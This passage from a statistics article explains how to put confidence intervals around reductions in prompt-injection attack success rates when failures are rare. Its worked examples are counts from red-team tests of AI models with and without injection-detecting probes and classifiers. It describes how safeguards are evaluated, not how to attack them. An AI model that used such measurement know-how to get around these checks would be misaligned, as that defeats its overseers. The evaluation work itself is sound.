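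Taking logarithms removes part of the skew. The three ratios in the table, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.11, have natural logarithms of −0.69, −1.61 and −2.20. The gaps between these logarithms are 0.92 and 0.59, which are much closer in relative size than the original gaps of 30 and 9 percentage points.

### Evaluations with no baseline failures

The baseline produces no failures with probability e^(−λ), the Poisson probability of a zero count when the expected count is λ. The estimated ratio is then undefined, because it is a positive number divided by zero if the treated condition had failures and zero divided by zero if it had none.

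The average over all evaluations therefore doesn't exist, and any calculation of bias has to leave out the cases with no baseline failures. Leaving them out creates a bias of its own:

| Expected baseline failures | Chance of none | Average estimate in the remaining evaluations, when the true reduction is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 85% |
| 2 | 14% | 77% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 74% |
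| 10 | 0.005% | 77% |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 78% |

When the baseline is expected to produce one failure, the average estimate of the percent reduction is too high. The reduction can't be calculated for evaluations with no baseline failures, so the only ones left are those in which the baseline did as badly as expected or worse. A developer who publishes a percent reduction only when it can be calculated will therefore tend to overstate the safeguard's benefit at very low baseline failure rates.

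The ratio remains unstable if the counts are approximated as normal, because a normally distributed denominator can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Franz notes that the ratio then has neither a mean nor a variance. If the numerator and denominator are also independent and both have a mean of zero, the ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, and averaging any number of such ratios is no more informative than taking a single one.

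### Variance of the log ratio

The delta method estimates the variance of a function of random counts by replacing the function with a straight line near the expected values. For the logarithm of a count x with expected value μ, the line is

ln x ≈ ln μ + (x − μ)/μ

A Poisson count has variance μ, so ln x has a variance of about μ/μ², or 1/μ. The logarithm of the risk ratio is the difference between two log counts plus a constant for the numbers of trials. The variances of independent counts add, even in a difference, so with the observed counts in place of the unknown expected ones,

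variance of ln(risk ratio) ≈ 1/x₁ + 1/x₀

Under the binomial distribution, the formula also subtracts 1/n₁ and 1/n₀. With 2,800 trials in each condition, this reduces the variance for Opus 5 from 0.2095 to 0.2088.

The smaller count contributes more to the sum. In most successful comparisons that is the treated count, as in these results from Anthropic's computer-use test with thinking:

| Comparison | Failures | Standard error of the log ratio | Share of variance from the treated count |
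|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, without and with probes | 200 to 143 | 0.11 | 58% |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, no probes | 200 to 15 | 0.27 | 93% |
| Opus 5, without and with probes | 15 to 7 | 0.46 | 68% |

Running more baseline trials would therefore add little precision to the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Even for the probes on Opus 5, an unlimited number of baseline trials would lower the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.38, because the seven treated failures would still contribute 1/7 to the variance.

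The baseline count still limits the precision of any observed reduction. If both conditions have the same number of trials and failures fell, x₁ is smaller than x₀, so the variance of the log ratio is more than 2/x₀. With five baseline failures, the standard error is at least 0.63. At that value, the 95% interval runs from the estimated ratio divided by about 3.5 to the estimated ratio multiplied by about 3.5. With fewer treated failures, this factor is larger.

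The delta method's straight-line approximation also gets worse as the counts fall. At λ = 5, it gives a variance of 0.20 for the log baseline count, but the exact variance, given at least one failure, is 0.26. As a result, delta-method intervals can contain the true ratio less often than their nominal level, as the simulations in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) show.

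### Fieller's theorem

In papers from 1932 to 1954, E. C. Fieller developed another way to put an interval around a ratio, without dividing by the noisy denominator. For each candidate value r of the risk ratio, the method checks whether the difference x₁ − r·x₀ is close enough to zero. If r is the true ratio, that difference averages zero, and a normal approximation describes it better than it describes the ratio.

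For Poisson counts with equal numbers of trials, the estimated variance of the difference is x₁ + r²x₀. The 95% confidence set contains every r for which the difference lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

(x₁ − r·x₀)² ≤ 3.84 × (x₁ + r²x₀)

Here 3.84 is 1.96 squared. Expanding both sides and dividing by x₀² gives a quadratic inequality in r:

(1 − g)r² − 2(x₁/x₀)r + (x₁² − 3.84x₁)/x₀² ≤ 0, where g = 3.84/x₀

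The quantity g measures how uncertain the denominator is. When g is below 1, the coefficient of r² is positive, so the parabola opens upward and the solutions form an interval between two endpoints. When g is above 1, the parabola opens downward and the inequality holds for arbitrarily large r, so the confidence set has no upper end. The value of g is 0.02 for 200 baseline failures, 0.26 for 15, 0.96 for four and 1.28 for three, so the 95% set is unbounded when the baseline has three failures or fewer. With four baseline failures, the set is bounded but still very wide. If the treated condition has one failure, a reduction of 75%, the upper end of the set is a risk ratio of about 13.

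With 3 baseline failures and 12 treated failures, the set still excludes risk ratios below 1.3, so it supports an increase of at least 30% but gives no upper limit. If the treated condition also has three or fewer failures, every term in the inequality is zero or negative for every r ≥ 0, and the set contains every possible risk ratio. At the 95% level, the method then cannot distinguish the elimination of all failures from an increase of any size.

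*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) explains these cases geometrically. The baseline estimate is the horizontal coordinate of a point and the treated estimate is the vertical coordinate, so the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. An ellipse around the point represents its uncertainty, and the confidence set consists of the slopes of all lines through the origin that meet the ellipse. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, where the baseline rate is zero, some of those lines are arbitrarily steep. If it contains the origin, the confidence set includes every slope.

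The cutoff between three and four failures comes from the normal approximation, which is poor for such small counts. Its 95% interval around three expected failures runs from −0.4 to 6.4, which includes zero, although even one observed failure proves that the rate is above zero. An exact Poisson interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Methods that work directly with the counts can therefore give a finite upper limit for the ratio whenever the baseline has at least one failure. They have the same problem as Fieller's method when the baseline has none.

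### Why some intervals have to be unbounded

For a broad class of problems, no valid method always gives a finite interval. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, studied models such as regressions whose explanatory variable is measured with error. They proved that no confidence interval for certain key parameters can have both guaranteed coverage above zero and a finite average length. Koschat (1987), in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution*, proved that no valid procedure always gives bounded intervals for the ratio of two means estimated with normal errors, and that within a large class of sensible procedures, only Fieller's has exactly the stated coverage.

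To prove this for failure counts, suppose that a method guarantees 95% coverage for every pair of true rates in which the baseline rate is above zero.

1. Choose any risk ratio R, and let the baseline rate p₀ shrink toward zero while the treated rate remains R × p₀.
2. The chance that neither condition has a failure is (1 − p₀)^n₀ × (1 − R·p₀)^n₁, which approaches 1. Almost every evaluation then produces the same data, (0, 0).
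3. The method returns one fixed set for those data. If that set leaves out R, the method misses the true ratio in almost every evaluation, and its coverage falls toward zero.
4. The set for (0, 0) must therefore contain R. Since R could be any value, it must contain every possible risk ratio.

The same argument holds for a coverage guarantee of 50% or 1%. Unless failures are certain, an evaluation can end with no failures in either condition. A valid method therefore has some probability of giving an unbounded interval, which makes the average length of its intervals infinite. When both counts are zero, the interval for the percent reduction has an upper limit of 100% and no lower limit.

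Suppose a method reports a 95% interval of 1/50 to 50 for the risk ratio when neither condition has a failure in 2,800 trials. If the true baseline rate is 1 in 28 million and the treated rate is 1 in 280,000, the true ratio is 100. About 99% of evaluations will have no failures in either condition, and the interval will miss the true ratio in all of them, so its coverage is at most about 1%.

No fixed number of trials can remove the problem, because the baseline rate can always be lower still. In *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, Hwang and Liu (1992) state that for errors-in-variables models, any confidence set of finite size has a minimum coverage of zero, no matter how large the fixed sample. This result does not apply to an evaluator who keeps sampling until enough failures occur, because that sample size is not fixed in advance.

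Reporting intervals only when they are finite does not help either. Tsao (1998) showed that, under some conditions, the minimum coverage among the finite intervals is also zero. If, at the rates in the last example, a developer published only when the baseline had at least one failure, almost every published comparison would have one baseline failure and no treated failures. These comparisons would show a 100% reduction even though the risk had risen a hundredfold. Even an exact 95% interval for the risk ratio, from 0 to 39, would exclude the true ratio of 100.

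The theorem also applies to the standard bootstrap, which resamples the observed trials many times and recomputes the ratio. Franz points out that the bootstrap's confidence limits are always finite, so its coverage can fall arbitrarily far below the stated level. Even when the baseline has three failures, about 5% of the resamples contain none, which leaves the ratio undefined. Discarding those resamples removes the cases in which the ratio could be extremely large. Franz describes a modified bootstrap, due to Hwang, that avoids this problem by resampling the standardized difference from Fieller's method instead of the ratio.

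In applied work, researchers have to choose between inaccurate coverage and some chance of an infinite interval. Wang (2015) needed an interval for a ratio to compare the relative risks of colorectal cancer for men and women, and found in simulations that existing methods often had one of these defects. Koschat's result implies that, for a ratio of normal means, any method that never gives an infinite interval must fall short of its stated coverage for some parameter values.

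### What a known lower limit on the baseline rate would buy

The proof depends on baseline rates arbitrarily close to zero, and a method that fails only at those rates might still work well in practice. One could object that nobody tests a safeguard against a baseline rate of 1 in 28 million, and for some evaluations this is a good objection. If Opus 5's expected baseline count really is 15, the chance of seeing no baseline failures is about 3 in 10 million, which an evaluator can ignore.

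Other baselines are already low enough to cause this problem. On the fixed set of 1,130 Gray Swan attacks, the published single-attempt success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2%. If Opus 5 becomes the baseline for a newer model and each attack runs once, the expected number of baseline failures is about 2.3. There is then a 10% chance of no baseline failures and an 81% chance of three or fewer, which would make Fieller's 95% set unbounded.

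The theorem would not apply if an evaluator knew that the baseline rate p₀ was at least some positive value ℓ. Chao, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* that a risk ratio cannot exceed 1/p₀, because the treated rate cannot exceed 100%. If p₀ is at least ℓ, the ratio is at most 1/ℓ, so every interval can be finite.

At low baselines, this limit is almost useless by itself. If ℓ is 1 in 10,000, the risk ratio could still be as high as 10,000. The treated results can tighten the limit. With no failures in 2,800 treated trials, a one-sided 95% upper limit for the treated rate is 0.107%. Dividing by ℓ gives an upper limit of 10.7 for the risk ratio, so failures could still have increased more than tenfold. If ℓ were 0.3%, the upper limit would be 0.36, and the evaluator could claim a reduction of at least 64%. That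 calculation doesn't use the new baseline run. Its denominator comes from outside knowledge, so the claim is only as reliable as that knowledge.

Such a limit also has to be known, and an estimate from the same small sample is too imprecise. Chao and colleagues give an example in which 5 of 60 people in the baseline group developed a disease. The estimated rate of 8.3% implies a maximum risk ratio of 12, but the 95% interval for that rate extends down to 1.3%, which would allow a ratio of about 75.

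Some evaluators may prefer to give no interval when the baseline has no failures. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* shows that under this policy, a lower limit ℓ on the baseline failure rate allows valid finite intervals only up to a critical confidence level. That level depends on the chance of seeing no baseline failures. If ℓ is 1 in 10,000 and the evaluator runs 2,800 baseline trials, that chance could be as high as 76%, so the guaranteed coverage cannot exceed 24%. A 95% guarantee would need about 30,000 baseline trials, enough to expect three failures if the true rate is ℓ.

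In a safety evaluation, a lower limit on the baseline failure rate is also hard to justify. Developers train models to drive failure rates toward zero, and a rate measured on last year's model or with a weaker attacker is little evidence of how low the current rate might be. A few baseline failures are evidence against an extremely low rate, but if there are none, a finite upper limit on the risk ratio has to come from an assumption.

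## Building an interval when both conditions have failures

When both conditions have at least one failure, evaluators can choose from many interval methods, and the conclusion sometimes depends on which one they choose. The table applies eleven of them to the fall from 15 successful attacks to 7 in Anthropic's test of its probes on Opus 5, with 2,800 attempts in each condition. The last column shows how the methods behave when failures are even rarer, using invented counts of five baseline failures and one treated failure in the same number of trials. Every calculation assumes independent trials.

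| Method | Percent reduction, 15 failures to 7 | Percent reduction, 5 failures to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation on the ratio | 12% to 95% | 37% to 123% |
| Log method | −14% to 81% | −71% to 98% |
| Fieller's method | −14% to 88% | −97% to 100% |
| Score method | −11% to 80% | −29% to 97% |
| Score method with skewness correction | −12% to 82% | −35% to 99% |
| Exact, conditional on total failures | −22% to 84% | −79% to 99.6% |
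| Mid-P version of the exact method | −13% to 82% | −44% to 99% |
| Dividing the ends of two Wilson intervals | −59% to 86% | −165% to 98% |
| MOVER, from the same Wilson intervals | −13% to 80% | −45% to 97% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys priors | −11% to 82% | −26% to 98% |
| Bootstrap | −11% to 86% | 0% to 100% |

With 15 and 7 failures, only the normal approximation on the ratio gives an interval that excludes zero, so a developer could claim a statistically significant reduction only by using that method.

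### The normal approximation on the ratio

This method treats the estimated ratio as normally distributed. The delta method gives it a standard error of

(x₁/x₀) × √(1/x₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₁ − 1/n₀)

when both conditions have the same number of trials. For Opus 5 this is 0.467 × 0.457, or 0.213. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a risk ratio of 0.049 to 0.885, which is a reduction of 12% to 95%.

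*Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (2026) includes a proof that an interval of this kind reaches its stated coverage as the samples grow, even with random noise added to protect privacy. That gives little assurance about the interval's coverage in an evaluation with seven failures.

The standard error is proportional to the estimated ratio, so an evaluation that gets a low ratio by chance also gets a small standard error. If the probes had no effect and the expected number of successful attacks was 11 in each condition, the ratio would have a standard error of about 0.43. The observed ratio of 0.467 would then be an unremarkable 1.25 standard errors below 1. The method instead uses a standard error of 0.213, which puts the observed ratio 2.5 standard errors below 1.

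The conclusion from this formula depends on which condition is the denominator. With the protected system as the denominator, the ratio is 15/7, or 2.14, and the formula gives an interval of 0.22 to 4.06, which includes 1. A sound method should not show an effect in one direction and none in the other, because the data are identical.

The error also always favors the safeguard. Suppose the probes have no effect and 22 attacks succeed in total, each equally likely to fall in either condition. The protected condition has seven or fewer of them 6.7% of the time, and the method then wrongly reports a reduction. A 95% interval should make that mistake about 2.5% of the time. The method would not report an increase for any split of the 22, so its overall coverage in this case is 93.3%. That is close enough to 95% to seem acceptable, so checking coverage alone would miss the bias.

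With five failures and one, the method gives a reduction of 37% to 123%, past the maximum of 100%.

### The log method

In 1978, Katz and colleagues applied the normal approximation to the less skewed logarithm of the ratio. Their interval is still the most familiar one for a risk ratio:

ln(x₁/x₀) ± 1.96 × √(1/x₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₁ − 1/n₀)

For Opus 5, the logarithm of 7/15 is −0.762 and the standard error is 0.457, so the interval on the log scale runs from −1.658 to 0.133. Exponentiating both ends gives a risk ratio of 0.191 to 1.143, and subtracting from 1 gives a reduction of −14% to 81%. Swapping the conditions only changes the sign of the logarithm, so the ends of the risk ratio interval become their reciprocals and the conclusion stays the same.

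The formula still relies on a normal approximation. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* (Möller and Ahrenfeldt, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that each count should be at least 5, or at least 10 in a stricter version. The seven successes against Opus 5 with probes meet only the looser threshold. With a single treated failure, the standard error is above 1, and the interval for five baseline failures and one treated failure has a lower limit of −71%, well below most of the alternatives in the table.

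### Score methods

A score method tests one candidate value at a time and keeps those compatible with the data. For each candidate, it calculates the standard error that would apply if that candidate were true. The log method instead calculates a single standard error from the observed counts.

The simplest example is the Wilson interval for one failure rate. As *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) derives it, the interval contains every rate p for which

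(x − np)² ≤ 3.84 × np(1 − p)

The textbook interval replaces p with the observed rate on the right-hand side. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for evaluations of AI agents because the textbook interval has zero width when no trials or all trials fail. For seven failures in 2,800 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 0.12% to 0.52%. For 15 failures, it runs from 0.32% to 0.88%.

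Koopman in 1984 and Miettinen and Nurminen in 1985 extended the idea to the ratio of two rates. With rare failures and equal numbers of trials, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

1. Choose a candidate risk ratio r. If it is correct, the difference 7 − 15r should be close to zero.
2. Estimate the expected counts under that assumption. The best estimate divides the 22 failures in the proportion r to 1, so the treated condition expects 22r/(1 + r) and the baseline expects 22/(1 + r).
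3. Calculate the variance of the difference. For Poisson counts it is the expected treated count plus r² times the expected baseline count, which simplifies to 22r.
4. Keep r if (7 − 15r)² ≤ 3.84 × 22r.

The solutions run from 0.196 to 1.113, so the reduction is between −11% and 80%.

Fieller's method tests the same difference but calculates its variance from the observed counts, as 7 + 15r². The two variances are equal at r = 1, so either both methods' intervals include zero or neither does. The methods give different results for large reductions. If the true ratio were 0.15, we would expect only about three failures in the treated condition, and that count would have a variance of about three. Fieller's method uses the observed seven as the variance instead, so its interval includes reductions as large as 88%.

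Without the Poisson simplification, software usually finds the ends of a score interval by trial and error. *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* warns that results can therefore differ slightly between packages, depending on how precisely each one searches.

The difference in step 1 is itself a little skewed when counts are small. Laud (2017), in *Equal-tailed confidence intervals for comparison of rates*, corrects for this by subtracting a term that depends on the estimated skewness. For Poisson counts and equal numbers of trials, Laud's formula reduces to something simple. At the 95% level, it amounts to subtracting 0.47 from each observed count in step 4 and leaving the total of 22 alone:

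(6.53 − 14.53r)² ≤ 3.84 × 22r

The interval for the reduction then runs from −12% to 82%. The correction hardly changes the interval when there are 15 failures at baseline and 7 in the other condition, but with 5 and 1 it lowers the bottom of the interval from −29% to −35%.

### An exact interval from the total number of failures

The log and score methods both use a normal approximation. An exact method uses the probabilities of the counts themselves, but these depend on the unknown baseline rate as well as the risk ratio.

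Conditioning on the total removes the baseline rate. If the counts are Poisson and both conditions have the same number of trials, each of the 22 failures belongs to the treated condition with probability

θ = R / (1 + R)

where R is the true risk ratio. If the probes do nothing, R is 1 and θ is one half. If they halve the number of attacks that succeed, θ is one third. The baseline rate affects how many failures there are, but not how they divide between the conditions.

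The comparison now depends on one proportion, 7 out of 22, and the Clopper–Pearson interval gives exact limits for it. The lower limit, 0.139, is the θ at which seven or more treated failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit, 0.549, is the θ at which seven or fewer would also occur 2.5% of the time. Converting these limits with R = θ/(1 − θ) gives an interval of 0.161 to 1.216 for the risk ratio, or −22% to 84% for the percent reduction.

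For binomial counts, the same reasoning gives an exact interval for the odds ratio. When failure rates are well below 1%, the odds ratio differs negligibly from the risk ratio.

When AI researchers have reported intervals, they have mostly used Clopper–Pearson intervals for single success rates. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate one for a jailbreak test with 75 successes on 150 prompts and get 41.7% to 58.3%. They note that commonly used jailbreak datasets have only 100 to 500 prompts and that papers rarely report any uncertainty.

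### Two separate intervals do not make one

A crude way to combine separate intervals for the two rates is to divide their limits. The lower limit of the risk ratio is the treated rate's lower limit divided by the baseline rate's upper limit, and the upper limit is the treated rate's upper limit divided by the baseline rate's lower limit. With the Wilson intervals for Opus 5, the risk ratio runs from 0.12/0.88 to 0.52/0.32. Calculated from the unrounded limits, this is a reduction of −59% to 86%.

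Dividing the ends of the two conditions' separate intervals gives an interval that is too wide. Each end combines full-margin errors in both estimates, in opposite directions, which rarely occur together when the errors are independent. On the log scale, this method adds the two margins, giving a + b, whereas independent errors combine as √(a² + b²). If the margins are equal, the interval is about 41% too wide and its actual coverage is about 99.4%. For 22 failures split at random between the conditions, the method wrongly excludes a reduction of zero only 0.4% of the time.

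Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, calculate intervals this way. They tested whether AI systems would write justifications for digital abuse of a woman. ChatGPT 5.2 complied with 61 of 320 requests when the woman was the user's long-term partner and with 11 of 320 when she was a stranger, a ratio of 5.5. Their formula gives an interval of 2.5 to 12.3, while the log method gives 3.0 to 10.3. Both treat the prompts as independent, although each scenario appears in five wordings. Their wider interval doesn't change the conclusion, since both intervals are far above 1. In a closer comparison, the wider interval could include 1 even if the effect were real.

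Lyu and colleagues call their formula the Newcombe method, but it differs from Newcombe's published method for the difference between two rates. *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) describes the published method as taking the square root of the sum of the squared distances from each estimate to the relevant end of its interval.

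The method of variance estimates recovery, or MOVER, applies this rule to ratios. For each candidate r, it builds an interval for the difference p₁ − r·p₀ and keeps r if that interval contains zero. Written as counts, the Wilson interval for the treated condition runs from 3.4 to 14.4 failures and the baseline interval from 9.1 to 24.7. The largest plausible reduction uses the distance from 7 down to 3.4 and the distance from 15 up to 24.7:

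(7 − 15r)² = 3.6² + (9.7r)²

The smaller solution is r = 0.195. The other end uses the opposite distances, 7.4 and 5.9, and gives r = 1.13. The reduction is between −13% and 80%, almost the same as with the score method. MOVER needs only the two separate intervals, so a reader can use it to compare published rates when a developer gives an interval for each one. It works best when those intervals are good. Laud replaces the Wilson intervals with Jeffreys intervals, whose errors are more evenly balanced between the two sides. For 15 failures and 7, that version gives −11% to 82%.

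### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each failure rate, updates it with the data, and calculates the distribution of the ratio. A 95% credible interval contains the true ratio with 95% probability if the priors and the model are right.

The usual prior for a rate is a Beta distribution, because updating it only requires addition. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and an evaluation has x failures in n trials, the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). Möller and Ahrenfeldt consider two standard priors, the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). With the Jeffreys prior, the posteriors for Opus 5 are Beta(7.5, 2793.5) with the probes and Beta(15.5, 2785.5) without them. An evaluator can draw many pairs of rates from these posteriors, divide the rate with probes by the rate without them, and subtract each ratio from 1 to get a reduction.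 The middle 95% of these reductions runs from −11% to 82%, and the posterior probability that the probes reduced attacks is about 96%.

Both priors influence the result when failures are rare. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so it gives only a 1% chance that the rate is below 1%. It acts like one extra failure in each condition, so 7 failures against 15 becomes 8 against 16, and the ratio moves toward 1. The Jeffreys prior adds half a failure to each condition. With 7 failures against 15, the choice of prior makes little difference, and the uniform prior gives an interval of −12% to 80%. With 1 failure against 5, the lower end of the interval is −26% under the Jeffreys prior and −37% under the uniform prior.

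According to Laud's summary, Agresti and Min found that the Jeffreys prior has much better coverage than the uniform prior, but that score methods do better than both. In *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Two Independent Binomial Proportions*, Price and Bonett (2008) derived a simple approximate Bayesian interval that needs no iteration and found that its coverage and width were very similar to the score method's.

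The main reason to prefer a Bayesian interval is that the evaluator has prior information, such as results from earlier tests of the same model with the same attacker. That information has to be relevant, and the evaluator has to state it, because with so few failures it can determine much of the interval.

### The bootstrap with independent trials

The standard bootstrap resamples 2,800 trials from each condition thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting ratios. For Opus 5, this gives an interval of −11% to 86% for the reduction.

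Resampling cannot add information about rare failures. When every trial is either a failure or a success, the resampled count of treated failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of seven, which the evaluator could have used directly and more quickly. The bootstrap also treats the observed counts of seven and 15 as the true averages, so any chance error in those counts carries over into the interval.

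The interval has another defect when the treated condition has three failures or fewer. At least 5% of the resamples then contain no treated failures, so the interval always extends to a 100% reduction, even though a single observed failure proves that the safeguard did not stop everything. Möller and Ahrenfeldt point out that if the treated condition has no failures, every ratio that can be calculated is zero and the interval has no width.

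### Studies of coverage

Comparing the methods properly requires calculating each one's coverage for many combinations of true rates. The intervals in the table are not enough to judge which method is right, because a narrow interval may come from a method whose coverage is below the nominal level. Laud warns against comparing methods on one dataset for this reason.

Fagerland and colleagues calculated each method's coverage exactly, using the probability of every possible pair of counts. They illustrate their results with groups of 10 and 40 and a true ratio of 2. The score method's coverage was almost always the closest to 95%. It worked quite well even in small groups, though its coverage could fall below 95% when the groups were unequal and the rates low. A version of the log method that adds half an event to each group sometimes had coverage well below 95%, even at rates where other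 methods worked well.

Price and Bonett found that the ordinary log method's coverage was far below 95% even with moderately large samples, while Fagerland and colleagues found that it was usually above 95%. Fagerland and colleagues attribute the difference to evaluations with no events in one group, where the formula breaks down. They treat the interval for such an evaluation as zero to infinity, which always contains the true ratio. When they exclude these evaluations, their results are in line with Price and Bonett's.

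Conditions with no failures are common when failures are rare. If the expected counts are five baseline failures and one treated failure, 37% of evaluations will have no failures in at least one condition. The log method can therefore look very cautious or quite unreliable, depending on how a study handles those evaluations.

Laud examined each side of the interval separately. A 95% interval for a ratio should miss the true ratio on each side 2.5% of the time, and Laud counted a method as accurate if its smoothed error rate on one side was between 2.25% and 2.75%. The table gives the percentage of combinations of true rates for which each method met this standard. The group sizes are numbers of patients in the binomial case and units of exposure in the Poisson case.

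| Method | Binomial, 30 per group | Binomial, 100 per group | Poisson, 30 per group | Poisson, 100 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with skewness correction | 89.5% | 97.8% | 91.9% | 97.9% |
| MOVER with Jeffreys intervals | 47.5% | 95.4% | 88.9% | 98.9% |
| Score without correction | 44.6% | 63.0% | 40.5% | 60.1% |
| Simple normal approximation | 8.1% | 16.8% | 34.1% | 58.2% |

These percentages do not measure how badly a method fails, because an error rate of 2.8% counts against it just as much as one of 10%. The ranking is still informative, and Laud concludes that evaluators should always avoid the simple normal methods. *Basic contrasts (single stratum)*, a guide to Laud's software, says that the uncorrected score interval tends to lie too close to a ratio of 1, even in large groups of equal size.

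Most of the combinations in the table involve rates far higher than those in a prompt injection test. Laud also looked separately at rates below 5%, where the expected number of events in a group of 150 is below 7.5. The score method with skewness correction was still the most consistent, while all the other methods had large regions in which their intervals missed the true value too often. Opus 5's event counts are similar to those in Laud's groups, and the difference in trials (2,800 versus 150) matters little because, as Laud also observes, the number of events determines the precision.

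### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% interval must have at least 95% coverage for every possible pair of true rates or only 95% coverage on average. An exact method meets the stricter standard. A score method is designed to have 95% coverage on average, and its coverage can be below 95% for some pairs.

The two methods give different results because failures come in whole numbers. Suppose again that the probes have no effect and that 22 failures divide at random between the conditions. The score method excludes zero if one condition has six or fewer failures, which happens 5.2% of the time, slightly above the allowed 5%. The exact method excludes zero only if one condition has five or fewer, which happens 1.7% of the time. No cutoff gives exactly 5%, so the exact method uses the stricter one to guarantee at least 95% coverage. Its coverage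 in this case is 98.3%, compared with 94.8% for the score method.

That extra caution makes real effects harder to detect. With one treated failure, the score method excludes zero once the baseline has seven failures, and the exact method needs eight. Fagerland and colleagues give a medical example in which the choice of test affected the conclusion. In a trial of epinephrine for children in cardiac arrest, 7 of 34 children survived for 24 hours on the standard dose and 1 of 34 on a high dose. Fisher's exact test, which conditions on the total, gives a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. An exact test that does not condition on the total gives 0.028, and a mid-P test gives 0.030.

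The test with a p-value of 0.028 is also exact, which shows that exact methods can be more or less conservative depending on how they guarantee their error rate. Unconditional exact methods consider every possible baseline rate and keep the error within its limit even at the worst one. Fagerland and colleagues compared two of them for ratios. Chan and Zhang's method limits the error on each side of the interval separately, while Agresti and Min's limits only the total. With groups of 15 and 5 and a true ratio of 3, average coverage was 99.4% for Chan and Zhang's method and 96.2% for Agresti and Min's. With a true ratio of 2, it was 98.8% and 98.9%, respectively. Agresti and Min's coverage is usually closer to 95%, but their interval is less suitable for a one-sided claim, such as "at least a 20% reduction", because it does not cap the error on that side at 2.5%.

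Studies that disagree about score methods have sometimes applied different standards. Santner and colleagues compared intervals for the difference between two rates and advised against the score method because its coverage was below the nominal 90% in nearly half of their cases. Newcombe and Nurminen objected that requiring coverage never to fall below the nominal level favors exact methods. They also pointed out that Santner and colleagues had tested Mee's score interval instead of Miettinen and Nurminen's. *Basic contrasts* similarly argues that Fagerland and colleagues' criticism of the Miettinen–Nurminen interval came from testing a closely related but inferior method.

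Laud calls the choice "a somewhat polarising issue" and prefers average coverage. Laud finds most persuasive the argument that error rates elsewhere in statistics are also only approximate, because they depend on a model's assumptions. This argument is especially strong for AI evaluations. An exact interval guarantees 95% coverage only if the trials are independent, and all of the successful attacks on Opus 5 in each configuration came from one scenario. Correlation within a scenario could reduce coverage by far more than the fraction of a percentage point by which the score method's coverage differs from 95% in the example above.

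The case for exact methods is strongest when a false claim of safety could do serious harm and the counts are tiny, because approximations are least reliable there. One compromise is the mid-P method, which gives up the strict coverage guarantee for a narrower interval. It counts only half the probability of the observed result when calculating each limit, which narrows the exact interval for Opus 5 from (−22%, 84%) to (−13%, 82%). Another is to make the score method more conservative by adding an adjustable correction, which is an option in Laud's software, *Package {ratesci}*.

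### Which method suits which counts

With about 20 or more failures in each condition, the choice of method hardly matters, and the log method works well enough and is easy to check by hand. It often works well enough even when one count is somewhat lower. In the comparison of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 without probes, failures fell from 200 to 15, and the log and score methods both give an interval of 87% to 96% for the reduction.

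With about 5 to 20 failures, the score method with skewness correction has the best support from coverage studies. MOVER with Jeffreys intervals is a good substitute when failures are rare enough for the Poisson model to apply. With 15 failures in one condition and 7 in the other, the two methods agree to within a percentage point. Laud's *Corrigendum* (2018) corrects the original 2017 article, so using maintained software is safer than copying the article's formulas.

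The methods can disagree substantially when either condition has fewer than five failures. With five failures at baseline and one in the other condition, the lower limit of the interval is −35% with the corrected score method and −79% with the exact method. The corrected score method is a reasonable default, but the exact conditional interval is better for claims that must meet the strictest standard. Publishing both failure counts lets readers calculate whichever interval they prefer.

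An evaluator should choose the method before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could pick one method and report that the fall from five failures to one was a reduction of at least 37%, or pick another and report that failures might have more than doubled.

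## Intervals when one or both conditions have no failures

The exact and approximate intervals for 15 failures and 7 covered a case where both conditions had failures. In some comparisons from Anthropic's browser-use test, at least one condition had none. Anthropic ran attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 environments with ten attempts in each, or 1,290 attempts per configuration. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking succeeded 0.93% of the time, or 12 times. With auto mode, which combines probes that flag injected instructions with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, no attacks succeeded.

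The estimated risk ratio is 0/12, so the estimated reduction is 100%. The log method cannot produce an interval here, because zero has no logarithm and the standard error includes 1/0. There is also reason to doubt that auto mode stops every attack, because in the same test one attack in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 despite auto mode, both with thinking and without.

This baseline is also artificial, because Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which always uses the probes, and switched them off to measure the bare model. A user who turns on auto mode already has the probes, so they would probably gain less than the comparison suggests.

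### A lower limit for the reduction

The exact method still works when the treated condition has no failures. Suppose both conditions have the same number of trials and the baseline has x failures. As before, each failure has probability θ = R/(1 + R) of coming from the treated condition, where R is the true risk ratio. The probability that all x failures come from the baseline is then (1 − θ)ˣ.

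The upper limit for θ, called u here, is the value at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − u)ˣ = 0.025, so u = 1 − 0.025^(1/x)

The risk ratio is therefore at most u/(1 − u). Since 1/0.025 is 40, this simplifies to

R ≤ 40^(1/x) − 1

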